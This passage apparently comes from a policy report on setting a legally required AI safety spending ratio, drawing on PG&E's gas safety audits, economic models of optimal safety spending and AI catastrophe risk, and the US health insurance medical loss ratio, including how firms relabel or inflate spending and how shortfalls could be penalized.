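The two experts agreed almost exactly on what PG&E had spent, but disagreed by $378 million on what the Commission had authorized. In every year except 2004, the Commission had approved a settlement instead of ruling on how much PG&E should spend on each kind of cost, so both experts had to infer the authorized amounts from the settlements.

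The two sides also disagreed about whether to count $22 million that PG&E had spent responding to the explosion. PG&E's expert included it, but Harpster excluded it because PG&E had incurred those costs by breaking safety rules. O'Loughlin had found that the company overspent on operations and maintenance by $19 million, so leaving out the $22 million would have turned that into a shortfall of about $3 million.

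*Modified Presiding Officer's Decision Regarding Alleged Violations* (Wetzell, 2015), a judge's draft ruling for the Commission, found that neither side's method could show whether PG&E had underspent, except in 2004. Both experts largely agreed that the company spent about $70 million less that year than the Commission had authorized. Even then, nobody could say how much of the maintenance shortfall was for safety, because PG&E's accounts did not record safety costs separately.

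The San Bruno investigation therefore did not prove that PG&E had collected money for gas safety and spent it elsewhere. A second Overland audit, of the smaller pipes that bring gas to homes and businesses, came closer to proving this. It found that PG&E had failed to use more than $50 million it had collected for those pipes between 1999 and 2010, according to Associated Press' *Audit* (2013). But Overland could not say exactly where that money had gone either.

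Wetzell nevertheless concluded that PG&E had broken the law by cutting its pipeline safety budget between January 2008 and the explosion. He did not need to know the authorized amounts, because California law requires a utility to keep its system safe regardless of what its customers have paid for. The company's own records gave him enough evidence. In 2008, its engineers said they would "strongly prefer" to send inspection devices through its higher-stress pipelines, but the company considered this too expensive at current funding. It inspected an average of 125 miles of pipe a year this way in 2005–2008, and 26 miles a year in 2009–2010.

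More spending was not always a good sign. In 2009 PG&E spent $6.3 million more than it had budgeted for pipeline maintenance, but only because it had to make emergency repairs. It then looked for savings elsewhere to make up the difference.

In April 2015, the Commission voted for a $1.6 billion penalty, the largest in California's history according to Troutman Energy Report's *PG&E Fined a Record $1.6 Billion by California PUC* (2015). The penalty was for PG&E's role in the explosion, so it does not show that the Commission had accepted Overland's figures.

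An AI law could avoid the argument over authorized amounts by making each developer file its required amount, the base used to calculate it and its accounting method before the year begins. Auditors should also have access to budget requests and refusals. Former members of OpenAI's Superalignment team say executives repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. If so, those requests and the replies would be better evidence than an annual spending total.

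### California's annual spending reports

PG&E began filing spending reports in 2011, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Risk Spending Accountability Reports*. In December 2014, the Commission ordered the utilities it regulates to compare their authorized and actual spending on reducing risk every year. In 2019, the Commission approved a format that covers the utilities' work as well as their spending.

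Utilities have to explain any difference in operating expenses that exceeds $10 million, or that exceeds both $5 million and 20%. The dollar thresholds for capital projects are twice as high. Where a utility can count its work in units, such as repairs, it must also explain any difference of more than 20% between the planned and actual number.

The most recent review of PG&E shows why a single total is not enough. The California Public Utilities Commission's *2024 Pacific Gas and Electric Company Risk Spending Accountability Report Review* (2025) found that the company spent $15.8 billion in 2024, 15.4% more than the Commission had authorized. But it spent only $424 million of the $583 million authorized for operating and maintaining gas transmission and storage, a shortfall of 27.3%. The regulator can see from this where to ask questions, though the shortfall does not prove neglect, since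 PG&E's needs may have changed after the Commission set the budget. An AI developer could also meet its overall ratio while cutting interpretability research by a quarter, and only an itemized report would reveal the cut.

An audit also needs to count the work done. PG&E spent $252.2 million on one programme for replacing worn equipment on overhead power lines, 74% more than the Commission had authorized. But each replacement cost 91% more than the budget had assumed, mostly because of higher labour costs. Those figures imply that PG&E made about 9% fewer replacements than the authorized budget would have covered at the expected price.

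A rise in spending can also result from earlier neglect. The Public Advocates Office, which represents customers before the Commission, complained that PG&E had underspent by $101 million over five years on the planned replacement of overhead power lines. In 2024 the company overspent by about $220 million on emergency replacements, including lines that had failed. The Office argues that the earlier underspending caused the overspending. This is another reason for an AI law not to count repairs after an accident as safety work.

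The reports do not guarantee that utilities do the planned work. Commission staff found errors in several of PG&E's tables, and the company reported whether work was complete for only some of its programmes. For PG&E's 2024 report, the staff mostly recommended better reporting the following year. When the Commission reviewed 2019 spending by San Diego Gas & Electric and Southern California Gas, it found a continuing pattern of underspending, with projects cancelled or deferred and costs moved between programmes.

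Safety research also has no obvious equivalent to a mile of inspected pipe. PG&E reports no units of work for information technology because it cannot divide that work into standard pieces. An AI developer could still report the chip-hours, researcher-years and completed studies under each heading. If its safety spending rose by 74% while its chip-hours and researcher-years fell, the regulator would know that the extra money had gone to higher prices.

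## Setting the share and deciding what gives way

Once a legislature has settled the base, the definition and the accounts, it still has to choose a percentage. The research offers three ways to justify one: matching capability spending, comparing the cost of safety work with the harm it prevents, and modelling what a developer gives up to do more safety work.

### Matching capability spending

Bengio and colleagues justified one third as rough parity with capability funding. Parity is easy to defend publicly, but it has no fixed connection to danger. Bengio and colleagues also report that training algorithms become about 2.5 times more efficient each year, so a developer could build an equally dangerous model next year with about 40% of this year's compute. If the developer did not spend the savings, parity would let it cut its safety spending by 60% too.

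An equal split would be right only if safety and capability work were equally valuable. Gan shows that when each use of compute has square-root returns, meaning that four times the compute produces twice the benefit, the best shares are proportional to the square of each use's value. If capability research is worth twice as much as safety research, it should get four times the compute, and vice versa. A modest disagreement about the value of safety research could therefore lead to a much larger one about its share.

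### Spending until the last dollar stops paying

Economists would have a developer keep spending on safety until the last dollar prevents only a dollar of expected harm. Suppose the first $1 billion of safety research prevents $6 billion of expected harm, the second $2.5 billion, the third $1.1 billion and the fourth $0.5 billion. The developer should stop at $3 billion, because the fourth billion prevents less harm than it costs, even though the whole $4 billion programme would prevent $10.1 billion of harm.

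Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, a firm should never spend more on computer security than about 37% of the loss it expects from a breach, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes. The best amount is often far lower, because the last weaknesses cost the most to remove.

This 37% is a share of the expected loss, so it can't be compared directly with one third of a research budget. The $50 billion developer in the earlier example has a 2% yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The public's expected loss is therefore $20 billion a year, and the ceiling would be about $7.4 billion. If only the developer's own expected loss of $1 billion a year is counted, the ceiling falls to $0.37 billion. The formula was made for security breaches and may not apply to AI disasters, and a regulator would need to know the yearly chance of disaster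 to use it.

### Jones's estimate for the whole economy

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applied the economic approach to the risk that AI kills everyone. His baseline assumes a 1% chance of this within ten years and that research could remove at most half of that risk. Under these assumptions, spending an entire year's GDP would achieve half of the maximum reduction, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%. He values each life at $10 million, roughly the figure US agencies use, and gives no weight to future generations.

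On these assumptions, optimal spending in his model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. Halving the initial risk lowers the optimal share to 8.3%, and counting one future generation as large as the present population raises it to 29.5%. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The optimal share averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was very small or the research did little to reduce it. He concluded that at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios, and the summary of his later book chapter repeats this.

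Jones's baseline figure looks too high on his own assumptions. US GDP is about $85,000 per person, so spending 15.8% of it a year for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. At $10 million per life, lowering the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000 per person. Jones values removing the entire 1% risk at $100,000 per person.

The model appears to compare ten years of spending with a value of life measured in single years of consumption, which understates the cost tenfold. If all ten years were counted, even the first dollar would return only about 41 cents, and optimal spending in the baseline case would be zero.

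A higher risk would reverse that. The return grows in proportion to the risk, so the first dollar would break even at a risk of about 2.5%. A survey that Jones cites found that AI researchers' median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Giving weight to one future generation would also make the first dollar worthwhile. But the case for spending then depends on numbers nobody has measured, especially how much risk a dollar of research removes.

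Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similarly large figure. They find that society should be willing to pay at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid the risk, even using the low estimates of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher known for his scepticism about such dangers. However, they assume that the payment would eliminate the risk, and research might reduce it by much less.

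Neither calculation produces a percentage for a developer. One percent of US GDP is about $290 billion a year, more than 20 times Anthropic's operating expenses for 2025. Most of that money would have to come from outside the developers' research budgets. Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research.

### What a larger share buys

Gan's model is more useful to someone drafting a ratio because it starts from a single lab. The lab divides its compute among capability research (50%), safety research (5%) and serving customers (45%). The model begins when AI can automate coding and ends when AI outperforms top experts at everything, which takes 18 months if nobody intervenes. During that time, humans could permanently lose control of AI.

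Safety research produces knowledge that reduces all later danger, and a larger share produces it faster:

y(s) = 0.5 + 0.5 √(s/5)

Here s is the percentage of all compute used for safety, and y is the speed of learning relative to its speed when s is 5%. The first 0.5 is how fast the lab learns without dedicated compute, perhaps by studying models already in use. The rest grows with the square root of s.

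| Safety share of all compute | Speed of learning | Gain per extra percentage point since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.00 | |
| 10% | 1.21 | 0.041 |
| 20% | 1.50 | 0.029 |
| 33.3% | 1.79 | 0.022 |
| 50% | 2.08 | 0.017 |

Doubling the share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by about a fifth. Raising it to one third, more than six times the original share, makes learning about 1.8 times as fast as at 5%. In the model, a month of learning lowers all later danger by about 8% at the 5% share and by about 14% at one third.

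The formula gives a good reason to expect diminishing returns, but its numbers are assumptions. Gan also tries a version in which nine tenths of learning needs no dedicated compute. In that version, raising the share from 5% to one third would speed up learning by only 16%, and a law that forced the change would achieve much less.

A drafter also has to convert the shares from percentages of all compute to percentages of research compute. In Gan's lab, safety's 5% of all compute is about 9% of research compute. To raise safety to one third of research compute, the lab could take 20 points from customers, which would bring safety to 25% of all compute, or 13.3 points from capability research, which would bring it to 18.3%. Both would satisfy the same statute, but learning would be 1.62 times as fast in the first case and 1.46 times as fast in the second.

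### Customers or capability research

If a lab takes compute for safety work from its customers, they get less service, but new models are not delayed. Taking it from capability research delays every later model, which gives safety researchers more time before each new danger appears but also means the lab spends longer working with each dangerous model.

In the model, halving capability research's share of compute would make 18 months of progress take only 4.1 months longer, because research speed depends on the square root of compute and the lab's total compute doubles every six months.

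Gan first takes compute for safety from customers, up to 14.8% of the total, then compares two sources for the next unit. For the same loss to customers, taking it from capability research would reduce danger by 25% more than taking it from customers. This advantage would reverse if safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as he assumes, because the lab would be exposed to danger for longer without learning enough to make up for it. Slower capability research also makes customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that the lab can release once its research is finished.

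Whether customers or capability research should give up compute therefore depends on how much of the released compute customers could use. If they could use all of it, their share would jump to 95% when the lab finished. They would lose a lot from a delay, so it would be better to take some of their compute now. If they could use no more than their original 45%, they would lose little from a delay, and capability research should give up compute instead. The better choice changes when customers could use 63.5%.

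The choice also depends on how much compute capability research starts with. If its share is above 64%, slowing it is the cheaper choice, however much compute customers could use later. Gan concludes that Anthropic should slow capability research, because at least 73% of its compute spending in early 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. But not all of that spending was on research, so research's share could be below 64%.

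The value of services to customers is just as uncertain. Gan assumes that it grows with the square root of the compute they receive. If it grows with the fourth root instead, so that the value of extra service falls off faster, the compute for safety should always come from capability research. If it grows with the three-quarter power, so that the value of extra service falls off more slowly, the compute should come from customer services even when customers could not use the compute released from research. Gan treats the growth rate as a choice about how to value services, so a regulator should not present the answer as a technical finding.

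The base of a spending ratio can also influence where developers find the extra compute for safety. The hypothetical lab spends $10 billion on research compute, including $0.6 billion for safety. To raise safety's share to one third, the lab must move $2.7 billion if it cuts other research, but $4.1 billion if it takes the compute from customers, because research compute then grows as well. A rule based on research compute therefore encourages the lab to slow capability research. If the base were all compute, the lab would have to move the same amount from either source.

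### How far the danger falls

Gan then lets a regulator reduce the danger as far as possible without costing customers more than 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months. The regulator may also delay any new level of capability by at most 12 months. These results all take the extra compute from customers:

| Safety's share of all compute | Catastrophe probability, high-risk case | Catastrophe probability, low-risk case |
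|---|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% | 25% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% | 16% |
| High at first, then falling to 5% | 51% | 14% |

These percentages follow from risks assumed in a single-author preprint and are not estimates of the real danger. The 75% probability comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the productivity of safety research to match the project's judgement that stricter safety checks would lower that probability to 40%. A reader who rejects those judgements has no reason to accept the results.

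The results also depend on the danger ending after 18 months. In a version where the danger continues at its full rate, a constant safety share of 14.5% still leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe. The model has only one lab, so it does not show how rivals would respond.

The comparison between the second and third rows is more informative than the levels. Customers lose no more under the falling share than under the constant one, but the falling share lowers the probability by almost 7 percentage points more in the high-risk case. This is because knowledge gained early protects against everything that follows. Customers also lose less when the lab takes compute from them early, because its models are weaker then and it has less compute to offer.

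A much simpler schedule gets most of this benefit. The lab could give safety 25.8% of its compute until it has made 30% of the expected progress in capability, then return to 5%, which would leave the probability at 52%. This early phase would still cover most of the period, because research speeds up as the models improve and the first 30% of progress takes about 12 of the 18 months.

Letting the regulator slow capability research as well improves the best result by less than one point, and the gain is this small only because the limit on customers' losses is tight. If customers could be made to lose about 30% of the value of their services, they would have so little compute left that taking compute from capability research would do them less harm than taking more of theirs, even if they could use everything that research later released.

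Capability spillover makes it harder to choose the share. Gan tests a case in which safety compute advances capability one fifth as much as capability compute does. With a constant share of 14.5%, the probability of catastrophe is 58.7%, compared with 58.1% without spillover, so the direct harm is small. The larger loss is that the regulator misses a chance to require more safety research, because new models arrive sooner and customers lose less than the regulator allowed for. Gan puts the loss from not knowing this at 5.4 points. This is a good reason to have auditors measure spillover, even under a rule that does not penalize developers for it.

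### Constant, rising or adjustable

A constant share is the easiest to write into law, and developers can plan for it. In Gan's model, a regulator who must set it before knowing how well safety research works loses little by guessing. Without spillover, the chosen share comes within 0.15 points of the best constant share in all ten cases he tests at this limit on customers' losses. But a constant share gives up the benefit of spending early, and in the high-risk case it leaves the probability 5.5 points higher than the simple two-stage schedule does.

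A share that rises with capability would follow the advice of Bengio and colleagues, who want strict requirements to take effect automatically when AI reaches certain milestones and to relax if progress slows. Developers of weak models would then have to spend a smaller share on safety. But a developer that would suddenly have to spend billions of dollars on reaching a milestone would have a reason to test its models late or half-heartedly, so outside evaluators would have to decide when the milestone had been reached.

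Gan's model starts only once AI can automate coding, so its falling share need not contradict this advice. A law could raise the share sharply at that point and lower it later. The case for lowering it is less certain. In some economic growth models, safety's share should rise over time, because richer societies value extra consumption less. Gan gets the opposite result partly because he assumes that a fixed share of a growing stock of chips never produces knowledge any faster. If, as models improved, safety research became more than about three times as productive, perhaps because researchers could study the dangerous behaviour directly, the case for reducing the share could disappear.

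A regulator with the power to adjust the share could respond to such evidence. It could start with a low share and raise it only once the research proved useful. This would limit the waste if safety research achieves little, but it would delay spending during the period when that spending is most valuable in Gan's model. An adjustable share would also attract constant lobbying and make planning hard for developers that contract for chips years ahead.

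The most workable rule would set a starting share and a higher one that takes effect at a defined milestone, then let the regulator change either within limits the legislature sets. If the starting share were 10% of the research budget, the hypothetical lab would spend $1.2 billion on safety, up from $0.9 billion, and a later share of 25% would raise that to $3 billion. Both percentages are illustrations, since no study yet supports a particular pair. The regulator should have to give a year's notice before raising either share and publish its evidence for the change, including what the previous increase paid for.

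## The US medical loss ratio

American health insurers have had to meet a legal spending ratio since 2011, so their record is the best available evidence of how firms behave under one. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 (often called Obamacare) requires them to spend at least 80% or 85% of their premiums on medical care and quality improvement. An insurer that spends less must refund the difference to its customers.

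Congress designed the rule to give customers value for their premiums, not to prevent disasters. The Affordable Care Act added it to the Public Health Service Act as section 2718, titled *Bringing down the cost of health care coverage* in the U.S. Code. An insurer's customers are also paying for medical care, whereas few of an AI developer's customers think of themselves as buying safety research. The insurers' experience can therefore show how firms respond to a required ratio, but not whether a ratio would make AI safer.

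### How the rule works

The minimum is 85% for insurance sold to large employers and 80% for insurance sold to small employers and individuals. States may set a higher minimum. The Department of Health and Human Services, which runs the scheme, may lower the 80% minimum in a state where it could destabilize the individual market. Congress left the detailed definitions to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, a body of state regulators, and gave it about nine months to write them.

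The federal regulations, in eCFR's *Formula for calculating an issuer's medical loss ratio*, set out the calculation:

Medical loss ratio = (medical claims + quality improvement spending) ÷ (premiums − taxes and regulatory fees)

The formula also adjusts for payments that compensate insurers with sicker customers. An insurer calculates a separate ratio for each of the three markets in each state, so a high ratio in Ohio cannot make up for a shortfall in Texas. Since 2014 the calculation has used three years of data, which stops one unusually healthy year from triggering a large refund.

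Small insurers get leeway because a few expensive patients can change their ratios greatly. According to FindLaw's *Credibility adjustment*, the full rule applies to an insurer with at least 75,000 life-years of experience, where a life-year is one person insured for one year. The regulations presume that an insurer with fewer than 1,000 complies, and those in between may have percentage points added to their ratios. A parallel rule for private Medicare plans adds 8.4 points for a plan with 2,400 member-months (200 people for a year) and 2.6 points for one with ten times as many.

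That reasoning does not carry over to AI developers, because a small developer chooses its safety budget, while a small insurer cannot control how many of its customers get cancer. A legislature that wants to exempt small developers needs another reason, such as the cost of paperwork.

Every insurer must file an annual report with the department, which publishes the results. Anyone can search the reports by company and state through *Medical Loss Ratio Data and System Resources*, a page run by CMS, the agency that administers the rule. Insurers must report outsourced work the same way they report their own, and must keep the data they used to divide shared expenses in case the department asks for it.

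Before the Affordable Care Act, 29 states had some kind of minimum ratio, but these rules were less successful than the federal one. The median minimum was only 65%, and officials generally reviewed the costs that insurers projected when they asked to raise premiums but did not check what the insurers then spent. In states that required at least 75% in the individual market, insurers that fell short provided more than 40% of coverage in 2010. An AI regulator that approved safety budgets without later checking what developers spent could expect the same result.

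### One insurer's rebate

Suppose an insurer sells individual policies in one state, with these results in millions of dollars:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premiums | 420 | 525 | 630 | 1,575 |
| Taxes and fees | 20 | 25 | 30 | 75 |
| Base | 400 | 500 | 600 | 1,500 |
| Medical claims | 300 | 380 | 490 | 1,170 |
| Quality improvement | 4 | 5 | 6 | 15 |
| Medical loss ratio | 76.0% | 77.0% | 82.7% | 79.0% |

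The three-year ratio is one percentage point below the minimum. The insurer multiplies that 1% by its 2025 base of $600 million and owes its customers $6 million. If it had 100,000 customers that year, they would get an average of $60 each. The insurer owes this even though its 2025 ratio was well over 80%, because the two earlier years pull down the three-year ratio.

If the law simply divided claims by premiums, the insurer's ratio would be 74.3% and it would owe about $36 million. The actual formula subtracts taxes from premiums and adds spending on quality improvement to claims, which reduces what the insurer owes by $30 million.

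The insurer would have avoided the whole rebate by reporting another $15 million of claims or quality improvement over the three years. It could have spent that money on patients or reclassified $15 million of existing expenses as quality improvement.

### What counts as quality improvement

Lawmakers let insurers count spending on quality improvement toward the ratio so that the rule would not discourage useful work such as helping diabetics manage their disease. But this gave insurers a reason to relabel office costs as quality improvement. For example, they lobbied to count spending on nurses' hotlines, according to the American Economic Association's *Capping health insurers' profit margins* (2019).

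The regulators responded with a detailed definition, now in eCFR's *Activities that improve health care quality*. An activity must be designed to improve health in ways that an insurer can measure objectively, and it must rest on medical evidence or recognized professional standards. It must also have one of five main purposes:

- improving health outcomes
- preventing readmission to hospital
- making care safer
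- promoting wellness
- using health data to improve care

The regulations then list 14 exclusions, among them marketing, fraud prevention, checking doctors' credentials and anything designed mainly to control costs. The last exclusion covers any activity that the regulations do not expressly include, so an insurer needs the department's approval before it can count spending on a new kind of quality programme.

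The rule on hotlines was a compromise. An insurer can count only the part of a hotline's work that meets the definition. Coaching a patient through managing asthma could qualify, but explaining a bill would not. This is sensible, but it requires keeping track of which calls qualify.

The department last amended the definition in May 2022. The current text covers only spending "directly related" to quality improvement, which makes it harder for an insurer to include a share of its head-office rent or its chief executive's salary. An AI law would need similar wording. Otherwise, a developer whose safety team makes up 10% of its staff could try to count 10% of its legal department and cafeteria costs as safety spending.

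A strict definition also has drawbacks, as the exclusion of fraud prevention shows. Suppose an insurer below the minimum could spend $1 million to stop $3 million of false claims. The $1 million would not count toward its ratio, and the $3 million of savings would lower the ratio and increase the rebates it owes. Customers would benefit, but the insurer would lose money.

AI regulators could copy the structure of this definition, with its short list of purposes, its exclusions and its requirement of approval for anything else. But the definition also relies on medical evidence, such as clinical guidelines that recommend a programme for diabetics. A developer that funds a new method for detecting deception in models often has no accepted standard to cite, because researchers are still trying to find out what works.

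### Insurers that own clinics

An insurer can also raise its ratio by paying more for care. This normally costs it money, but an insurer whose corporate group also owns clinics can pay those clinics more and keep the money within the group.

The insurer in the table needed another $15 million in its numerator. Suppose it paid $150 million to its own clinics in 2025. If it had paid them 10% more for the same visits, its claims would have risen by $15 million and its three-year ratio would have reached exactly 80%. This would have shifted $15 million of profit from the insurer to its clinics, and the group would have avoided the $6 million rebate without providing any additional care.

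Many groups could now do this. The Center for American Progress (2026), a think tank, describes "mass consolidation" of insurers, medical providers and the companies that manage drug benefits, and expects it to be hard to reverse. Common ownership might also lower costs by coordinating care, so it does not prove that a group inflates its prices. To find out, an investigator would have to compare what an insurer pays its own clinics with what it pays independent ones for the same treatment in the same area.

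AI developers could do the same thing with a safety ratio. A developer could set up a sister company to run safety experiments, pay it $500 million for work that cost $300 million, and count the full $500 million as safety spending. This would be harder to detect than the insurer's scheme, because there may be no independent laboratory selling the same experiments at a market price. A law could avoid the problem by counting an affiliate's work at what it cost the affiliate, with no profit added.

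### How insurers reached the minimum

The rule gives insurers with low ratios little reason to hold down claims, although politicians hoped it would lead them to cut their premiums. An insurer that collects $100 in premiums and pays $79 in claims must refund $1. If it lets claims rise to $80, it pays that dollar to a doctor instead, and its profit is the same. Bargaining hard with hospitals would cost the insurer money, and its customers would get the savings.

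*Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2019) tested whether this happened, using insurers' financial reports from 2005 to 2013. It compared for-profit insurers whose average ratio in the five years before the rule was too low to comply with a second group, made up of insurers that already complied and nonprofits, which the rule exempted at the time. If both groups' costs would have continued on their earlier paths without the rule, any new gap between them after 2010 was probably due to it.

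In the individual market, the first group had an average ratio of 71% before the rule, compared with 87% for the second. This is how the first group then changed relative to the second:

| | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical loss ratio (percentage points) | +6.6 | +8.2 | +9.4 | +7.3 |
| Claims per customer | +4.8% | +9.5% | +11.2% | +6.8% |
| Premiums per customer | −3.6% | −1.0% | −0.8% | −2.5% |

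(The last column comes from a separate calculation, so it is not the average of the other three.)

The affected insurers had been about 8 points short of the required ratio on average, and they raised their ratios by almost that much. On these figures, higher claims payments account for roughly three quarters of the increase over the whole period and more than 90% of it by 2013.

Cicala and colleagues conclude that premiums were unaffected, but this is a little too strong, because the margin of error around the 2.5% fall runs from a fall of about 7% to a rise of about 2%. When they accounted for how far each insurer was below the minimum, they found a clear fall in premiums in the first year, which then faded. Perhaps insurers cut prices at first because it was quicker, and later discovered that they could let costs rise instead.

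In the employer market, claims rose by about 2%, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change. Most of these insurers had already been close to the minimum, and the data combined small and large employers, which have different minimums.

The effect of higher claims on patients depends on why claims rose. The affected insurers might have attracted sicker customers, covered more of each bill, or become less careful about costs. Cicala and colleagues think the first explanation is unlikely, because even if enrolment had grown by 20%, the new customers would have had to cost 42% more than existing ones to explain the rise. They could not tell how much of the rise came from each of the other two. Patients paid less themselves if insurers covered more of each bill, but may have gained nothing if insurers became less careful and paid hospitals higher prices.

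Other parts of the Affordable Care Act also took effect around 2011, including one that let people stay on their parents' insurance until 26, and may have affected the study's two groups differently. The method also cannot detect changes that affected all insurers equally. But costs jumped in the year the rule began, and they rose more at insurers that had been further below the minimum, as one would expect if the rule was responsible.

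Relabelling seems to have played a smaller part. Quality improvement was only about 1% of premiums, so an insurer would have had to report far more of it to close an 8-point gap, and regulators might have noticed. Total adjustments to claims, including quality improvement, were only about 2 points larger for insurers that would otherwise have owed a rebate.

AI developers have much more room to relabel spending, since the hypothetical lab's ratio ranged from 7.5% to 25% depending on the definition. The lab would also have a reason to overpay for safety work. If the law requires it to devote one third of its research spending to safety, every extra dollar it reports as safety spending allows it to spend two more on capability research.

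One possible safeguard is to let a regulator reject wasteful spending. The American Economic Association notes that regulators of electricity companies decide which costs are legitimate, and that health insurers faced no such review. An AI regulator could refuse to count compute that a developer bought for its safety team at twice the normal price, but would find it much harder to say that a $50 million experiment should have cost $20 million.

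### Ratios, rebates and savings

The average ratio across the individual market rose from 84.1% in 2011 to 92.9% in 2016, according to Zhao, an economist who studied the rule. The rule does not account for all of this increase. The average was already above 80% in 2011, and *How the ACA's Medical Loss Ratio Rule Protects Consumers and Insurers* (Hall and McCue 2019) explains that most insurers in this market lost a lot of money in the law's early years. An insurer that charges too little for its policies will have a high ratio whatever the law requires.

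The government has sometimes overstated the rule's benefits. CMS estimated customers' savings by comparing actual premiums with what insurers would have charged for the same claims at their old ratios. If an insurer pays $100 in claims and charges $125, its ratio is 80%. At its old ratio of 75%, it would have charged $133 for those claims, so this method gives a saving of about $8. But if the rule had caused claims to rise from $93.75 to $100, the insurer would also have charged $125 at its old ratio without the rule, and the customer would have saved nothing.

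An AI regulator could make a similar mistake. If developers raised their average safety ratio from 6% to 20%, the regulator might report billions of dollars of new safety research without checking how much of the increase came from counting work the developers were already doing, or from higher prices for the same work.

The evidence on overhead is less reliable. Several early studies found that ratios rose after 2010, especially in the individual market and at for-profit insurers, but they used only one year of data from before the rule, which was too little to show whether the rise had already begun. The same problem affects Cicala and colleagues' finding that administrative costs seemed to fall by about 14% at the affected insurers. Those insurers might have become more efficient, or they might have stopped paying people to keep medical costs down.

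It is also unclear whether the rule drove insurers out of business or improved care. Enrolment at the affected insurers did not fall noticeably, but the study excluded those with fewer than 1,000 customers, which might have been the most likely to leave. Congress let the department relax the rule in individual states because of the risk that insurers would leave. An AI law could include a similar power, but a developer threatening to leave would then have a reason to exaggerate its difficulties.

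Rebates have been substantial in total but modest for each customer. Insurers paid about $1.1 billion for 2011, the first year, and much less for the next two. McGough, Ortaliza and Cox (2026), in *2026 Medical Loss Ratio Rebates*, give the more recent amounts:

| Year of payment | Total rebates |
|---|---|
| 2020 | $2.5 billion |
| 2021 | $2.1 billion |
| 2024 | $958 million |
| 2025 | $1.6 billion |
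| 2026 (insurers' estimate) | $759 million |

The 2025 payments went to 8.6 million people, an average of about $190 each. The total since 2012 should reach about $15.1 billion once insurers pay this year's rebates. The rule does not apply to employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves. These employers cover about two thirds of people with insurance through work.

An insurer that keeps its ratio at exactly 80% pays no rebate, even if it would have spent only 70% without the law, so low rebates do not mean that the rule has stopped working. High rebates can also reflect profits from earlier years. The record payment in 2020 came largely from high profits in 2018, after insurers had raised premiums steeply. In 2025 insurers in the individual market spent an average of 93% of premiums on claims, but some still expect to pay rebates for that year because of their profits in 2023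 and 2024.

Such delays would matter more for AI, because developers' budgets grow quickly. Suppose a developer's research budget is $6 billion, $12 billion and $24 billion in three successive years. A three-year ratio of one third would require $14 billion of safety spending in total. The developer could spend nothing on safety for two years and $14 billion in the third, although safety research in the first two years might have been the most valuable. An AI law should therefore use a shorter period or add a minimum for each year.

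### Why a medical claim is easier to check

When an insurer pays for a hip replacement, several people outside the company know about it. The hospital recorded the operation and the payment, the surgeon has notes, and the patient has a new hip. An auditor can compare the insurer's records with the hospital's, and can check a claimed payment of $30,000 against what other insurers paid for the same operation.

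A paid claim for an operation shows that the insurer spent money on medical care, which is all the ratio requires. It does not prove that the patient needed the operation or that the price was fair. Such claims make up most of an insurer's numerator, and spending on quality improvement, which is harder to judge, adds a small amount.

An AI developer usually proposes a safety experiment itself, runs it on its own chips, pays its own staff and decides what the results mean. Nobody outside the company receives anything. Nearly all the spending in a developer's numerator would resemble insurers' spending on quality improvement, which regulators needed five purposes and 14 exclusions to define.

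A developer could make part of its spending easier to check by paying outsiders. If it gave a university $10 million to study its models, the university would have its own records and would probably publish the results. An auditor would still have to confirm that the university was independent and that the developer did not get the money back through another contract.

### What a shortfall should trigger

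A spending ratio needs a consequence for firms that miss it. Insurers that fall short ordinarily pay their customers a rebate, which is a natural choice because the shortfall is roughly what the customers overpaid. Congress also allowed the department to set penalties to enforce the rule.

An AI developer that misses its safety ratio has not necessarily overcharged anyone. Many of the people it has put at risk have never used its products. A refund would give the most money to its biggest customers, perhaps companies that use its models to write software, and would not fund any safety research.

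Suppose the hypothetical lab must spend $4 billion on safety research but spends only $3.6 billion. A legislature could do one of four things about the missing $400 million:

| Consequence | Who gets the money | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rebate | The lab's customers | It does not fund safety or compensate others at risk |
| Fine | The government | It does not fund safety unless the law reserves the money |
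| Carry-forward | The lab's own safety teams, later | The lab can put off the work |
| Payment into a fund | Outside safety researchers | The lab can buy its way out of doing its own research |

A fine has to exceed the shortfall to have much effect. If the lab were fined exactly the amount of its $400 million shortfall, it would lose nothing by ignoring the rule. If auditors caught only half of all shortfalls, it would pay $200 million on average and save money by breaking the rule. The fine would then have to be at least $800 million to remove that advantage.

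However, a large fine for missing the ratio also makes it more tempting to relabel other spending. A lab that is $400 million short and faces an $800 million fine has a strong reason to find $400 million of other work that might pass as safety research. The law should therefore always penalize a lab more for hiding a shortfall with a false report than for admitting it.

Carry-forward adds the missing amount to the next year's requirement. It suits honest mistakes, such as a forecast that turned out too low, but a fast-growing lab would gain from the delay. If its required spending doubles to $8 billion the next year, the missing $400 million falls from 10% of the requirement to 5%. The law could discourage labs from delaying by adding a surcharge and limiting carry-forward to a small amount.

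Paying into a fund keeps the money in safety research and takes the choice of projects away from the lab. If the lab could not find good uses for the last $400 million, it could pay that money into the fund, where outside researchers might find some, instead of wasting it on poor projects just to reach its target.

The most sensible rule would combine these. The lab could carry forward up to 5% of its requirement, or $200 million, for one year with a 10% surcharge, adding $220 million to its next requirement. It would immediately pay the other $200 million into the fund, plus a 25% surcharge, for a total of $250 million. Fines would be for labs that reported falsely or refused to pay. The percentages are illustrative, but paying into the fund should cost more than doing the research, or developers would have little reason to keep their own safety teams.

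## Spending quotas in other industries

The medical loss ratio requires insurers to spend money on care, not safety. Rules in China and South Korea are more like an AI safety quota, because they make firms in risky businesses reserve money for preventing accidents or break-ins. But the best evidence on how firms respond to a fixed percentage comes from a Chinese tax break for research and an Indian law on social spending.

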